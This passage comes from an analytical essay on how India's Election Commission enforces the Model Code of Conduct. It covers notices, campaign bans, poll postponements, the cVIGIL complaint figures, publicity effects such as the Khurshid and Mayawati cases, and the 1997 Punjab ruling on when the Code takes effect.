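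Households might also have more to spend because they have more work. A study summarised by IIM Bangalore (2020), a business school, found that rural people got up to 2.5 extra days of work in the period before an election, compared with a usual 16 days a month. Some of this work came from public job schemes. Mitra and Mitra (2025), the journal version of the Kent study, adds employment surveys to test this explanation and finds that total wages cannot account for the extra spending. The increase in spending is larger in closely fought areas, as expected if parties were buying votes. But it is absent among the poor, which would be surprising if parties were buying the cheapest votes.

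The 2017 paper's estimate of the total extra consumption over a five-year round of state elections, around 9 percent of India's GDP, is too large to rely on. In 2009 that would have been roughly 120 billion dollars, while outside estimates of spending by parties and candidates on that year's national election were about 3 billion.

Even without the total, the evidence suggests that vote-buying happens during the covered period. Bribing voters is already a crime, so legal penalties do not appear to have stopped it either. Limits on campaign spending are also legally binding, but Kapur and Vaishnav (2011), in *Quid Pro Quo*, cite an audit of 24 constituencies in 1999 in which the average winner spent 8.3 million rupees. The legal limit ranged from 1.0 to 2.5 million.

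### What a convincing test would need

Kapur and Vaishnav come closest to having data that could isolate the Code's effect, because their figures are monthly. They obtained cement sales in 17 states from April 1995 to March 2010, a period with 52 state elections. Sales fell by 12 percent in the month of a state election. They argue that builders run short of cash because they are secretly paying for politicians' campaigns.

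The builders' explanation fits these figures better than the Code does, although a freeze on new public works could also reduce cement sales. The Code usually starts some weeks before the vote, but sales did not fall in the month before the election. The fall was only 5 percent in national elections, but it reached 38 percent when a state held state and national elections at once. Campaigns need more money when the two elections coincide, whereas the Code's restrictions on public works do not become several times stricter.

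A study of the Code itself would need to use dated government orders rather than cement data, counting each state's new grants, transfers, tenders and official advertisements by week. If the Code works, these counts should drop in the week the Commission announces the election and recover when the Code stops applying. Governments know roughly when the announcement will come but not the exact day, so a sudden drop when it comes would be hard to attribute to anything else.

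The count must also start well before the covered period and end well after it. Suppose a department normally issues 100 orders a week and the Code cuts this to 10 a week for eight weeks. The Code appears to have prevented 720 orders. But if the department issued 200 extra orders in the month before the announcement and 320 extra in the two months after the election, the department only moved 520 of the 720, and the Code prevented the other 200.

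Campaigns distract ministers and take officials away from their desks, which could reduce the number of orders even without the Code. National elections avoid part of this problem because the Code then binds state governments that are not up for election, as it did in Tamil Nadu in 2024, and their ministers have less to gain from a new grant. By-elections are also useful because the Code usually does not apply in neighbouring districts, which can serve as a comparison. To distinguish a backlog of transfers from a new government's purge, a researcher could compare states that re-elected their government with states that replaced it. A backlog should appear in both, but a purge only in states that replaced their government.

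Nobody seems to have published such a study, even though much of the raw material must exist in the files of state governments.

### What the Code stops, moves and misses

The best evidence so far that the Code stops anything concerns administrative work during the campaign. Officials in Tamil Nadu suspended a routine exercise that no minister was obviously trying to exploit, and the Ministry of Defence once asked permission to buy cooking oil. Civil servants this cautious probably also block some improper orders, but nobody has counted them.

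Much of what the Code blocks probably happens anyway at another time. A teacher's transfer can be delayed from April to July, for example, and such delays probably account for some of the increase in transfers after elections. A government can also act before the Code begins, for instance by making cash transfers just before the Commission calls the election. Outlook India points out that the Code largely doesn't cover this period.

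The Code seems not to affect the road-building cycle because the decisions are made before it takes effect and it permits the construction. It fails to stop vote-buying because the payments are secret and the recipients do not want to complain. None of these studies measures ministers' promises at rallies, the conduct most people associate with the Code.

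## Escalation: what the Election Commission can do after a warning

No screening committee checks a minister's rally promises in advance, so the Commission can respond only after they are made. Its possible responses range from sending a letter to cancelling an election. It sends letters in every campaign, occasionally bars politicians from campaigning, and rarely cancels polls. It has apparently never withdrawn a party's recognition for breaking the Code.

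### From a letter to a campaign ban

The mildest response is a general instruction with a vague warning. In November 2026 the Commission wrote to five states with elections approaching. It had received complaints that retired officials re-employed by state governments were summoning election officers to meetings, so it applied the Code's restrictions on serving staff to these officials too. The Hitavada's *MCC rules now applicable to retd Govt officials engaged by States* (2026) reports that the Commission warned it would view any breach "seriously", but mentions no penalty.

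When the Commission suspects a politician or party of breaking the code, it sends a notice describing the complaint and asking for a reply. Notices are common. Newslaundry's *Election Commission's model code* reports that within days of announcing the 2024 general election, the Commission had sent them to parties, candidates, state governments and the central government. Ignoring one can have little consequence. Mayawati, the leader of the Bahujan Samaj Party, had until 12 April 2019 to answer a notice about a speech, and three days after the deadline she had neither replied nor been penalized.

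If the Commission finds a breach, it can advise, warn or censure the speaker. On 5 April 2019 it advised Yogi Adityanath, the Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP) chief minister of Uttar Pradesh, to be careful in future. He had called the Indian Army "Modi's army", as Frontline's *Under scrutiny* (2019) recounts. On 9 April he told a rally that if Ali, a revered figure in Islam, was with the opposition, then the Hindu god Bajrangbali was with the BJP.

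A campaign ban is the first step that takes something from the offender. In *EC restrains Adityanath, Mayawati, Azam Khan, Maneka from poll campaigning*, Mohan and Aryan describe two bans from the 2014 general election, when the Commission barred Amit Shah of the BJP and Azam Khan of the Samajwadi Party from campaigning in Uttar Pradesh. Shah promised not to disturb public order, and the Commission lifted his ban within days. Khan made no such promise and stayed banned. This is how Ayres and Braithwaite's enforcement pyramid should work, with the regulator easing off once an offender cooperates.

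### Officials, police and cancelled polls

The Commission has more control over civil servants. A 1988 legal amendment placed officials on election duty under its discipline, although lawyers disagreed about how far this power extended. Lok Sabha's *Statement by Minister* (1993) records Atal Bihari Vajpayee, a future prime minister, reading out the law minister's 1988 assurance that such staff would come under the Commission's "disciplinary authority". The attorney general had just told Parliament that the Commission controlled these officials but was not their disciplinary authority.

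In practice the Commission can have officials moved at short notice. In March 2024, two days after announcing the general election, it ordered the removal of the home secretaries of six states and the police chief of West Bengal. The removals were more a precaution than a punishment, but they took senior officers away from the state governments they served.

Outside the election machinery, the Commission often depends on others to act. Frontline reports that Kalyan Singh, the governor of Rajasthan, publicly wished the prime minister another term. The Commission found that he had exceeded his authority and sent its finding to the president of India, who ignored it.

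If a breach of the Code is also a crime, the Commission can have district officials file a police case. Newslaundry reports that the Commission relied on criminal statutes in the first days of the 2024 campaign, including in a case from Karnataka. A prosecution can take much longer than a campaign, so it may not affect the election. The Commission also doesn't always start one. In 2019 a BJP-sponsored television channel kept broadcasting election material without the required certificate during the last 48 hours before the first phase of voting. Frontline considered this a continuing violation of the 1951 Act, but the Commission registered no case.

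Cancelling a poll is much rarer. On 15 April 2019, three days before the constituency of Vellore in Tamil Nadu was due to vote, the Commission recommended that the president cancel the election there. According to The Wire's *#PollVault*, the reason was the alleged use of money to influence voters. The president then cancelled the election. This stopped anyone who was paying voters from buying that election, but it also deprived rival candidates and voters who had taken no money of their polling day.

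### Paragraph 16A

The most severe penalty for a party is the loss of its recognition and symbol under paragraph 16A, which the Commission added to its rules in February 1994. Under the Election Commission of India's *Election Symbols (Reservation and Allotment) Amendment Order, 1994* (1994), the Commission may act against a recognised party that fails or refuses to observe the Code, shows "defiance by its conduct or otherwise", or disobeys the Commission's lawful directions. The Commission sets the terms of any suspension.

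More than 21 years passed before the Commission suspended any party's recognition for disobeying it. In June 2015 it suspended the National People's Party, a minor party recognised in the small state of Meghalaya and allied with the national government. According to Millennium Post's *EC suspends recognition of Sangma's party* (2015), the party had failed to file a statement of its election spending. An official told the Deccan Herald that the suspension was "a final notice before derecognition" and that the party could end it by filing the statement. The Commission seems never to have used paragraph 16A over a campaign speech or a minister's misuse of office.

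Newslaundry suggests this is because a party that lost its recognition during a campaign would go to court, and the case could easily outlast the election. The penalty would also hurt every candidate who relied on the party's symbol, most of whom would have had no part in the offence.

### The postponement of August 1993

Six months before paragraph 16A, Chief Election Commissioner T.N. Seshan had tried something far more drastic in a dispute about police. Two constituencies in Tamil Nadu, Palani and Ranipet, were due to hold by-elections on 19 August 1993, and Seshan did not trust the state government to keep order. On 27 July he directed the national government to send central police forces within four days, without waiting for a request from the state, whose ruling party was "unlikely to make such request for its own partisan reasons".

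The government told the Lok Sabha (1993) on 3 August that the Home Ministry had asked Tamil Nadu what it needed and had sent the seven companies of police the state requested. The ministry had also told Seshan that the Constitution did not mention sending forces to a state that had not asked for them. Seshan called this view "narrow and pedantic". On 2 August he postponed every election under the Commission's control until the government accepted his reading of the Constitution, under which only the Commission could decide what staff and police an election needed and discipline the staff.

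The Rajya Sabha, Parliament's upper house, debated the order the next day (*Postponment of Election by the Chief Election Commissioner*, 1993). Satya Prakash Malaviya counted 31 postponed elections: 17 to state assemblies, nine to the Rajya Sabha, three to the Lok Sabha and two to state legislative councils. He said that Seshan had gone on strike and that the government should arrest him under a law on essential services.

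Other members had better arguments. S.R. Bommai, a former chief minister of Karnataka, knew of no provision that let the Commission call off elections wholesale. He added that some of these elections involved only a few hundred elected representatives, who had little need of paramilitary protection to vote. Yashwant Sinha objected that states such as West Bengal and Gujarat would lack proper representation in the upper house. He also thought Seshan should have taken his grievance to all the party leaders before acting.

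Several members suspected that the government was secretly pleased. Seshan had said elections would wait until 18 December, which would also delay the November elections in four states that the governing Congress party had reason to fear. Nobody produced evidence of collusion, but the suspicion shows a weakness in Seshan's penalty, since postponing an election does not punish a government that expects to lose it.

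On the day Seshan issued the order, the Bombay High Court suspended it for one election in Pune at the request of Sharad Pawar, the chief minister of Maharashtra. In Lok Sabha's *Constitutional Crisis Arising out of the Orders by the Chief Election Commissioner* (1993), the minister for parliamentary affairs reported on 10 August that the Madras and Calcutta High Courts had suspended it too, and that elections were going ahead. Somnath Chatterjee, an opposition member, replied that the courts could save only elections already under way, because only the Commission could call new ones. Nitish Kumar, one of Seshan's defenders, pointed out that Seshan had been raising the matter since April and that the prime minister had treated it casually.

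The dispute over the two by-elections ended in the Supreme Court on 20 August. The Supreme Court of India's *Election Commission Of India v. State Of Tamil Nadu And Ors* (1993) records the government's complaint that the Commission's demands kept changing and had reached 17 companies of police that morning. The government's lawyer said it could not provide police on that scale at every polling booth in a general election, but could do so here as "a one-time exercise". The judges accepted the offer and told the Commission to set the dates. They thought the Commission's view of what security an election needed should normally prevail. They did not decide whether the Commission could give the government orders, and they asked both sides to settle such differences without "public confrontations".

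Seshan therefore got more police for two by-elections, but the government never gave the general undertaking he had demanded. In October the government enlarged the Commission, so he no longer ran it alone.

He would have had a stronger legal case if he had postponed only the two by-elections. In an earlier case from Haryana, the Supreme Court of India had left the Commission the final decision on whether an election could go ahead, unless it acted arbitrarily or in bad faith. Stopping 29 other elections to win an argument about police in Tamil Nadu was much harder to defend, and it gave candidates and state governments across the country a reason to sue.

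### The bans of April 2019

At a Supreme Court hearing on 15 April 2019, the Election Commission's lawyer said its power was "very limited". The Court was hearing a petition to make the Commission act against politicians who appealed to religion and caste, and the judges had asked what it had done about Mayawati's overdue reply. The lawyer said the Commission could send notices and advisories and, after a repeat offence, register a complaint, but it could not derecognise a party or disqualify a candidate. The judges summed this up as "toothless and powerless" and threatened to summon the chief election commissioner within half an hour.

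Mohan and Aryan report that by that afternoon the Commission had barred Adityanath and Mayawati from campaigning. It had barred two more politicians by the end of the day.

| Politician | Position | What the Commission objected to | Length of ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yogi Adityanath (BJP) | Chief minister of Uttar Pradesh | Setting Ali against Bajrangbali | 72 hours |
| Azam Khan (Samajwadi Party) | Candidate in Rampur | Indecent remarks about a rival candidate | 72 hours |
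| Mayawati (Bahujan Samaj Party) | Party leader | Asking Muslims not to vote for the Congress party | 48 hours |
| Maneka Gandhi (BJP) | National minister | Telling Muslims she would not work for them unless they voted for her | 48 hours |

Adityanath's ban began at six the next morning and covered rallies, road shows, interviews and statements in any media. Officials said he received the longer ban because the Commission had already warned him on 5 April.

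The lawyer's account of the Commission's powers was wrong. The Commission had imposed campaign bans in 2014, and paragraph 16A explicitly allows it to withdraw a party's recognition. Five days before the hearing, it had stopped the release of three films about politicians until the election was over, citing *Gill*, the 1978 judgment that lets it act on matters the law doesn't cover. It is hard to tell from outside whether its officials had stopped thinking of powers they seldom used as real options or were reluctant to confront powerful politicians, but either is possible.

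The next day, according to Bar & Bench, the judges remarked that the Commission seemed to have got its powers back, and its lawyer replied, "We found we have powers". Mayawati tried to challenge her ban at the same hearing. The judges declined to hear her and told her she could appeal, which was little help against a 48-hour ban that had already begun. They also kept the petition open so the petitioner could return if there were further breaches.

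The Court punished no politician itself, but it made inaction embarrassing for the Commission and then left the Commission's orders in place. This raised q, the probability of escalation in the compliance condition. On the morning of 15 April, a party leader who believed the Commission's lawyer had little reason to fear anything worse than a letter for a first offence. By nightfall, the same leader had reason to fear a harsher penalty.

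But relying on a court has drawbacks. The Commission acted because a private citizen had sued and the judges happened to be impatient. The same judges could also weaken the Commission. When the producers of one of the films appealed, the Court told the Commission to watch the film and report back in a sealed cover, which many people thought undermined the authority the Court had just recognised. Acting quickly also caused a problem. Mayawati complained that the notice had accused her only of seeking one community's votes, whereas the order treated her speech as communal incitement, a charge she would normally have been able to contest before being penalised.

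There is little sign that the bans changed anyone's behaviour for long. The Commission banned Khan in 2014 and again in 2019. The 2019 bans began with more than a month of the election remaining, so even the longest covered less than a tenth of the time left.

### Whether the Code is really unenforceable

Sanjay Hegde represented the petitioner in that case. In Kochi Post's *The Will of the Election Commission and the Model Code of Conduct*, he and Pranjal Kishore argue that the Code is "not an entirely unenforceable code". In their view, the Commission has the powers it needs, and whether it enforces the Code is "only a question of will". If they are right, India's experience provides little evidence about codes without penalties, because it is a case of ordinary regulation by an agency that often chooses not to regulate.

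Paragraph 16A lets the Commission penalise a breach of the Code itself, so the Code is unenforceable only in the courts. This does not establish whether people obey the Code because of these powers.

Some evidence suggests that compliance depends on the Commission's power to punish. The best-documented compliance comes from civil servants, whom the Commission can have moved or disciplined. It has much less power to punish politicians, who are also much less careful about following the code.

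Strict enforcement began in 1991, three years before paragraph 16A existed, so that paragraph's penalty cannot explain the change. Seshan's readiness to stop elections might explain some of it, but his major postponement came two years after strict enforcement began.

The pattern of breaches also poses a problem for Hegde and Kishore. Politicians appeal to religious hatred even though doing so is already a crime, while governments often refrain from laying foundation stones during a campaign, which is not a crime. The two are hard to compare, because laying a foundation stone takes officials and a budget, and nobody has counted the breaches of either rule. Still, severe penalties in law have plainly not been enough to stop appeals to religious hatred.

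The objection is therefore partly right. Compliance with the Code does not depend on goodwill alone, and an enforcer with no power over civil servants would probably achieve much less. But a power constrains an offender only if the enforcer can use it quickly, the offender has something to lose, and the offender expects the enforcer to use it. Paragraph 16A meets few of those conditions in the middle of a campaign.

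### What severe steps cost

A severe penalty often harms people who did not break the rule. The Supreme Court noted in 1993 that Tamil Nadu had long complained about its two empty seats and had no real part in the quarrel between the Commission and the national government. The state accepted the Commission's estimate of the police it needed, but its voters still had to wait for the seats to be filled.

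Party leaders can see these drawbacks too, and may conclude that the Commission will never impose such penalties. In the earlier example, with its invented figures, a breach gains a party 10, has an 80 percent chance of being noticed, and carries a public cost of 2 if it is. If the response is immediate, the party complies only if the probability of escalation multiplied by the penalty exceeds 10.5. A short campaign ban with a penalty of 15 must then be more than 70 percent likely. Losing recognition might be a penalty of 500, so a probability of just over 2 percent would be enough. But a party that has seen no such penalty for a breach of the Code in more than thirty years may well put the probability below that.

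An enforcer can make extreme threats believable by carrying one out. In November 1994, the year after it postponed elections, the Commission refused to extend a deadline for giving voters photo identity cards. It then said it would not call the elections in Bihar and Orissa until state officials certified that every eligible voter had a card. People took this seriously enough to go to court within weeks, fearing that neither state would vote before the middle of March (Supreme Court of India 1995). Once again, voters would have borne the harm, though they could not make their state government issue cards faster.

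A campaign ban avoids most of these problems. It applies to the person who gave the speech, can begin the next morning, and leaves every candidate on the ballot. But a ban of two or three days does a politician little harm. The Commission could make bans tougher without any new power by keeping each one in place until the politician promises to behave, as it did in 2014.

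## Publicity: when public blame stops a breach and when it rewards one

The force of a censure or a short campaign ban depends largely on who hears about it and what they think of the offence. In Deccan Chronicle's *Codes & conduct* (2015), a former government law officer calls public opinion the Code's "moral sanction" and compares the Commission to a cricket umpire, who can signal that a player is out but cannot drag anyone off the field.

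### How a breach becomes public

Rival parties make many of the most serious complaints. They have the staff to follow each other's campaigns and a strong incentive to report breaches, including some that turn out to be untrue. In the first two months of the 2024 national election, 25 delegations from 16 parties complained to the Commission in person.

Officials also monitor campaigns, with video teams filming rallies, other teams reviewing the footage, and flying squads going out to check reports. The Commission sends observers to constituencies, and in April 2026 Tenkasi District's *The public may contact the Election Observers* (2026) invited people in one part of Tamil Nadu to complain directly to the observers.

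An observer's work can bring the Commission bad publicity. In early 2012 an observer named Pawan Sen stopped a motorcade belonging to Robert Vadra, a member of the Congress party's leading family. Hours later, news broke that the Commission was sending Sen back to Goa, and people on Twitter accused it of protecting Congress. Bansal (2012), in *Killing the election umpire*, says the transfer had been in progress for a week before the incident.

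Since 2019, voters in national elections have been able to report breaches through a phone app called cVIGIL. Users, who may remain anonymous, take a photo or record video or sound, and the app attaches the location. The complaint goes to a district control room, which can send a flying squad, and the Commission promises a response within 100 minutes.

The app is useful for reporting misconduct that a passer-by can photograph, but much less so for misconduct inside a government office. The Hitavada reported, for example, that re-employed retired officials had been calling meetings with election officers.

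When the Election Commission of India thinks a politician may have broken the code, it posts its notice to that politician on its website. Its 2024 page *Updates From ECI* lists notices and orders to named politicians among voter turnout bulletins and lists of expenditure observers. A determined reader could use the page to work out who had broken the code and how often. In 2009 the Commission told its officers to compile this record themselves in a public register of violations by party. Factly's *The What, Why, and How of the Model Code of Conduct* (2024) reports that no such public database exists.

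### What the complaint figures leave out

The Election Commission of India does publish totals, including those for 2024 in *Citizens join big time with EC to check electoral malpractices* (2024) and those for 2026 in *General Elections and bye-elections 2026* (2026). The table also includes Factly's figures for 2019 and the figures that the Chief Electoral Officer, Delhi, published for the 2025 Delhi election in *CVigil App Delivers Outstanding Results in Delhi Election 2025* (2025).

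| Election | cVIGIL complaints | Disposed of | Resolved within 100 minutes | Found correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National, 2019 | 142,250 | 99.6% | Not given | 77% |
| National, 2024 (to 15 May) | 424,317 | 99.9% | Nearly 89% | Not given |
| Delhi, 2025 | 5,920 | 99.9% | Not given | 88% |
| Four states and Puducherry, 2026 (to 19 April) | 323,099 | Not given | 96% | Not given |

The 2026 count of complaints stops four days before West Bengal began voting. The Election Commission of India's closing note, *General Elections to Legislative Assemblies and bye-elections 2026* (2026), reports that officials seized cash, liquor, drugs and other inducements worth 14.4 billion rupees, but gives no final number of complaints.

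A complaint is "disposed of" once officials close it, even if it was false. In Delhi, 696 of the complaints were untrue. The more serious complaints that reach the Commission's headquarters can also be closed without a finding of breach. By 6 May 2019, the Commission had dealt with 43 of the 49 it had received in that year's election and found a breach in 28, according to OrissaPOST's *EC takes decision on 43 out of 49 model code complaints* (2019).

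Most cVIGIL complaints are also about minor breaches. According to the Election Commission of India's *ECI's C-Vigil app a big hit with voters* (2024), illegal hoardings and banners made up 73 percent of the first 79,000 complaints in 2024, while money, gifts and liquor made up less than 2 percent. A squad can take down a banner within the hour, so an app that receives mostly banner complaints will have a high disposal rate.

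The totals are also a poor guide to where politicians misbehave. Kerala Kaumudi's *More than two lakh cases registered in Kerala; fast action on cases* reported that the state of Kerala alone had produced 209,661 complaints by 20 April 2024, 183,842 of them about posters and banners. That is about half of the national total for mid-May, from a state with less than 3 percent of India's people. Kerala also led in 2019. The more likely explanation is that its residents are keener to use the app, not that its politicians are so much worse than everyone else's.

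The Commission credits cVIGIL with a "substantial reduction" in illegal hoardings, but gives no count of hoardings. Complaints roughly tripled between the two national elections. More people using the app could explain the increase, but the complaint figures are not evidence of a reduction.

In the first two months of the 2024 election, parties and candidates made about 425 complaints, and the Commission had acted on or disposed of 400, or 94 percent. Election Commission of India's *Commission's second Suo motu report on two month's enforcement of MCC* (2024) states in its subheading that no major complaint was pending from any party "except INC and BJP", the country's two largest. The pending complaints concerned divisive statements by star campaigners, the leading speakers whom each party formally names, so the 94 percent excludes some of the hardest cases. The report also sorts complaints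 by the party that made them, so a reader cannot tell how the Commission treated each party when it was the accused. The Quint's *27 Cases, 1 Notice, No Action* counted at least 27 opposition complaints against Prime Minister Narendra Modi since 2019, none of which had led to concrete action.

### The law minister who backed down

On 8 January 2012, while campaigning in Uttar Pradesh, the national law minister and Congress party member Salman Khurshid promised to double a quota of government jobs for religious minorities to 9 percent. The BJP complained. S.Y. Quraishi, the chief election commissioner at the time, recalls four days of hearings with lawyers on both sides. Congress argued that the promise was in its manifesto, but the manifesto gave no specific figure for Muslims. The Election Commission censured Khurshid.

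On Saturday 11 February Khurshid told an election meeting that he would go on fighting for the quota even "if they hang me". The Commission held an emergency meeting that day and wrote to the president of India. According to The Siasat Daily's *Khurshid in trouble again as EC writes to President*, the letter called a minister's defiance of the Commission "unprecedented". The president passed it to the prime minister. Governance Now's *EC may put lid on row with Khurshid* (2012) recounts that Congress disowned Khurshid's comments. By Monday night he had written to the Commission to express regret. The Hindu quotes his letter as saying "I bow to the wisdom of the Election Commission", and the Commission dropped the matter.

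The censure had not stopped Khurshid, and the Commission imposed no new penalty between Saturday and Monday, but the subject of the argument changed. Congress had been happy to argue about whether minorities should have more government jobs, in a state with many Muslim voters. After Saturday the argument was about whether the law minister could ignore a constitutional body, and the prime minister had to deal with it. Khurshid's own party now had a reason to want him to stop. In the compliance condition, R, the harm the public's reaction does to the violator, rose sharply because a different audience was reacting.

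Quraishi also used the threat of publicity in private. After the censure, several Congress politicians attacked the Commission, and Quraishi complained to the prime minister's media adviser. He warned that if he told the press what was happening, "your government will run for cover". The prime minister telephoned the next day and asked to meet. This is Quraishi's own account, given fourteen years later in Open Magazine's *'I'll Commit Suicide'*, and it flatters him. Still, the threat is plausible, since the Commission had few other ways to put pressure on ministers who had only criticized it rudely.

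Khurshid's regret came five weeks after the promise and did not undo the breach. News reports of the quarrel kept repeating his promise to the same voters. By 21 February another minister, Beni Prasad Verma, had promised quotas in front of the cameras while Khurshid sat on the platform clapping. The Commission sent Verma a notice, and he pleaded what Bansal calls "amnesia".

### The covered elephants

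In the same election, the Commission had to decide what to do about the very large statues that Mayawati, then chief minister of Uttar Pradesh, had put up in parks with public money. They depicted her and elephants, the symbol of her Bahujan Samaj Party (BSP). Governance Now's *Do you agree with the EC's order to cover all statues* (2012) counted about 11 statues of Mayawati and 77 of elephants in Lucknow and Noida.

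Opponents had asked the Commission to take the elephant symbol away from the party. The Commission refused in an order dated October 2010, because voters across India recognised the party by its elephant, but it warned that it would act at election time to keep the statues from giving the party an advantage. On 7 January 2012 it ordered officials to cover all the statues. The work cost 290,091 rupees, less than 6,000 dollars, according to an extract from Quraishi's memoir in The Caravan.

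Mayawati obeyed the order and used it to her advantage. *Cover order is anti-dalit* (Rawat, 2012) reports that she called it "one-sided and anti-dalit" at a press conference on her birthday. (Dalits, whom other castes long treated as untouchable, are the core of her party's support.) Then, with a smile, she thanked the Commission for national coverage that would have cost her party tens of millions of rupees. Her party was already telling Dalits that they were its opponents' real target, according to NDTV (2012). Pictures of elephants in pink wrapping kept the Commission trending on Twitter for three days, and a commenter quoted in Global Voices' *India* (2012) predicted that a covered statue would get more attention than an uncovered one.

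Quraishi replies that the Commission applies the Code without asking who gains from it, which is a reasonable rule for an election regulator. He also points out that officials take down the prime minister's portrait and even calendars in government offices before every election. But 77 wrapped elephant statues are much more noticeable than a missing calendar. The Commission had considered padlocking the two parks for 500 rupees, which would have drawn less attention, but its legal adviser worried that someone would sue for the right to walk there.

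Nobody measured whether the coverage won Mayawati any votes, but if it did, they were too few for her party to win the election. The Allahabad High Court upheld the order on 24 January, and Quraishi complains that the press virtually ignored the ruling. NDTV reports that the Commission later told all parties not to use public money to publicise their symbols. Where parties obey that rule, there should be no such symbols to cover up.

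### Breaches that embarrass and breaches that win votes

Publicity works best against breaches that almost nobody will defend. A minister who takes an official car or aircraft to a rally gains some convenience, but few voters will like the minister better for it. Advertising at public expense is similar. In 2024, after complaints from Congress and another opposition party, the Commission told the national government to stop sending WhatsApp messages promoting its development programme. The Election Commission of India's *ECI states position on enforcement of MCC during first month* (2024) also records an order to remove government hoardings, photographs and messages from metro trains, petrol pumps and highways. The government could comply without disappointing its supporters.

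Promises of jobs or money and appeals to religious or caste feeling are different, because their intended audience welcomes them. Publicizing these breaches can help the offender by carrying the message to people who missed the rally.

Whether the offender denies the act or repeats it is a rough guide to whether public blame stops a breach or rewards it. Khurshid had openly defied the Commission three years before the Deccan Chronicle column claimed that nobody ever had. The column says alleged offenders had always denied the charge or explained it away. Verma fits both groups, because he made his promise loudly to the crowd and then said he could not remember it when the Commission asked. Mayawati's statues don't fit neatly in either group. Her rivals presented them as a scandalous waste of poor people's money, while her supporters could see them as honouring a Dalit leader.

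A public rebuke can win votes, as an invented example shows. Suppose a million voters hear that a party's speaker has been banned from campaigning for remarks about a religious minority. Of these voters, 300,000 share the speaker's feelings, and 2 percent of those vote only because of the news, which gives the party 6,000 extra votes. Another 600,000 would never have voted for the party, so it cannot lose them. The remaining 100,000 are undecided but leaning towards the party, and 3 percent of them leave in disgust. The party loses those 3,000 votes but still gains 3,000 overall. If the offence had been a free ride in a government helicopter, the party would have lost the same 3,000 votes and gained none. The result would also change if the ban angered enough opponents into voting, and no party can know the real numbers in advance.

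The 2019 campaign fits this account fairly well. *New Lows in the Indian General Election Campaign* (Sen, 2019) concludes that even T.N. Seshan was better at stopping governments from exploiting their position than at stopping hateful speech. Seshan shamed some politicians by having election events filmed and publicising violations, but Sen thinks such exposure has had little effect in recent years. For example, Yogi Adityanath continued to make communal speeches after he received a warning in early April. Sen mainly blames the Code's lack of legal force, but a speaker whose audience likes the offence has a reason to repeat it even when the law also forbids it, as it does here.

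Party leaders can change this if they want to. Newslaundry's *Is the Election Commission letting political leaders get away with MCC violations?* (2019) reports that Seshan asked the prime minister to dismiss two Congress leaders, including Sitaram Kesri, for breaking the Code, and that no politician repeated the offence during that election. As with Khurshid, the Commission had taken its complaint to someone above the offender who had more to lose from the row. In 2019 the Commission told parties to keep the armed forces out of the campaign, but Modi himself asked young voters to dedicate their votes to those who had carried out an air strike in Pakistan, and nobody in his party could discipline him. Sen also argues that Modi's style encouraged the opposition to reply with personal attacks, so each side's breach gave the other an excuse.

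In March 2024 the Commission announced that it would hold party presidents responsible for their star campaigners' speeches. This could work where a campaigner embarrasses the president, but it is less likely to work where the campaigner is more powerful than the president. It can also make it less clear who is to blame. The notice over Modi's Banswara speech, for example, went to the BJP's president and did not name Modi.

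A politician can even campaign against the enforcer. Before the 2002 election in Gujarat, Modi, then the state's chief minister, was angry that the chief election commissioner, J.M. Lyngdoh, had not gone along with the BJP's election plans. *As Khurshid tries to do a Modi, history is repeated as farce* (Singh, 2012) describes how Modi kept calling him by his full name, James Michael Lyngdoh, which sounded Christian to a mostly Hindu electorate. Further criticism from Lyngdoh would only have given Modi more to campaign on.

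### Whether voters punish breaches

There is very little evidence on whether Indian voters punish a party for breaking the Code. The judgments about 2012 and 2019 come from observers of the campaigns and press coverage, none of whom measured votes. Two of the four politicians banned in April 2019, Azam Khan and Maneka Gandhi, ran for Parliament that year and won. If voters punished them, it wasn't enough to defeat them, though both might have won by more without the bans.

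India votes in phases, which would allow a better test. Only people in later phases could react to a ban imposed a week after the first phase. A researcher could compare the change in the banned politician's party's results since the previous election between the two groups, though later phases cover different places and other events during the campaign could also affect the vote. Vote totals would not show how the party's supporters and undecided voters each reacted, so a survey could ask the two groups separately whether they had heard of the ban and what they thought of it. The study would need a reliable list of breaches and their dates, which the register that the Commission ordered in 2009 could have supplied.

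## Timing: when the code starts, how fast it acts, and whether law would slow it

The Code comes into force when the Commission announces an election. The formal legal notice that calls the election, known as the notification, follows days or weeks later. Governments have argued that the Commission has no authority over them until the notification, and some have spent heavily just before the announcement, when nobody disputes their freedom to do so.

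### The Punjab case

On 22 December 1996 the Congress government of Punjab announced benefits for farmers, traders, women, war widows, pensioners and students, some starting on 1 January. The state assembly's term ran until 15 March, but on 30 December the Commission announced an election for early February. The same day it faxed the state's chief secretary to say that the Code now applied and that it would take a very serious view of payments from discretionary funds or transfers of election officers. The governor did not issue the election notification until 13 January.

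Harbans Singh Jalal, a former member of the assembly, asked the Punjab and Haryana High Court to quash the fax and order Punjab's government to go ahead with its benefits. He had once led the farmers' wing of the Akali Dal, a rival of the party whose schemes he was defending. *Harbans Singh Jalal vs Union Of India* (1997) records that the national government supported him, arguing that the Commission's authority began with the notification, that governments had never been parties to the Code, and that a breach had no legal consequences. Punjab's government also thought the Commission had overstepped its powers, but said it had obeyed every instruction out of respect for a constitutional body.

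That last statement is unusually good evidence that the Code can work without legal force. A government told a court that it had followed a rule that hurt its own campaign and that it believed the Commission had no right to impose. The government may not have complied out of respect alone, since the fax went to the civil servants who would have had to release the money.

The Commission replied that if the Code began only at notification, it could do nothing about ministers who broke the rules before then. Some national parties had even asked the Commission to start the Code three months before polling.

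The election was over by the time the court ruled in May 1997, but both sides still wanted an answer. The precedents looked bad for the Commission, because the Supreme Court had said several times that an election runs from the notification to the declaration of the result. But the High Court noted that one of those judgments had quoted an English legal encyclopedia, which said that for some purposes an election begins once the contest is "reasonably imminent". In 1968 a Supreme Court judge had also condemned spending public money in constituencies "on the eve of elections" as an evil practice, even if it was not a corrupt one. The High Court reasoned that the eve of an election must come before the election starts. Since Article 324 made the Commission responsible for a fair election and no statute prevented it, the court held that the Commission could apply the Code from the announcement.

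The argument about the word "eve" is weak, since the judge in 1968 was not discussing notifications. The practical argument is much stronger, because once ministers know the polling date, they have a strong incentive to hand out money quickly, and a Code that began only at the notification would give them time to do it. In Punjab, such a Code would have covered the last 25 days before the vote instead of the last 39.

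### Two weeks or three

The national government appealed to the Supreme Court and then settled with the Commission. They agreed that the Code would start at the announcement, and the Commission accepted a limit on how early it could make that announcement. In 2004 *Frontline* reported the limit as two weeks before the notification. *Electoral Reforms* (2013), by the Parliamentary Standing Committee on Personnel, Public Grievances, Law and Justice, gives it as three weeks, as did a deputy election commissioner who testified to the committee in July 2013.

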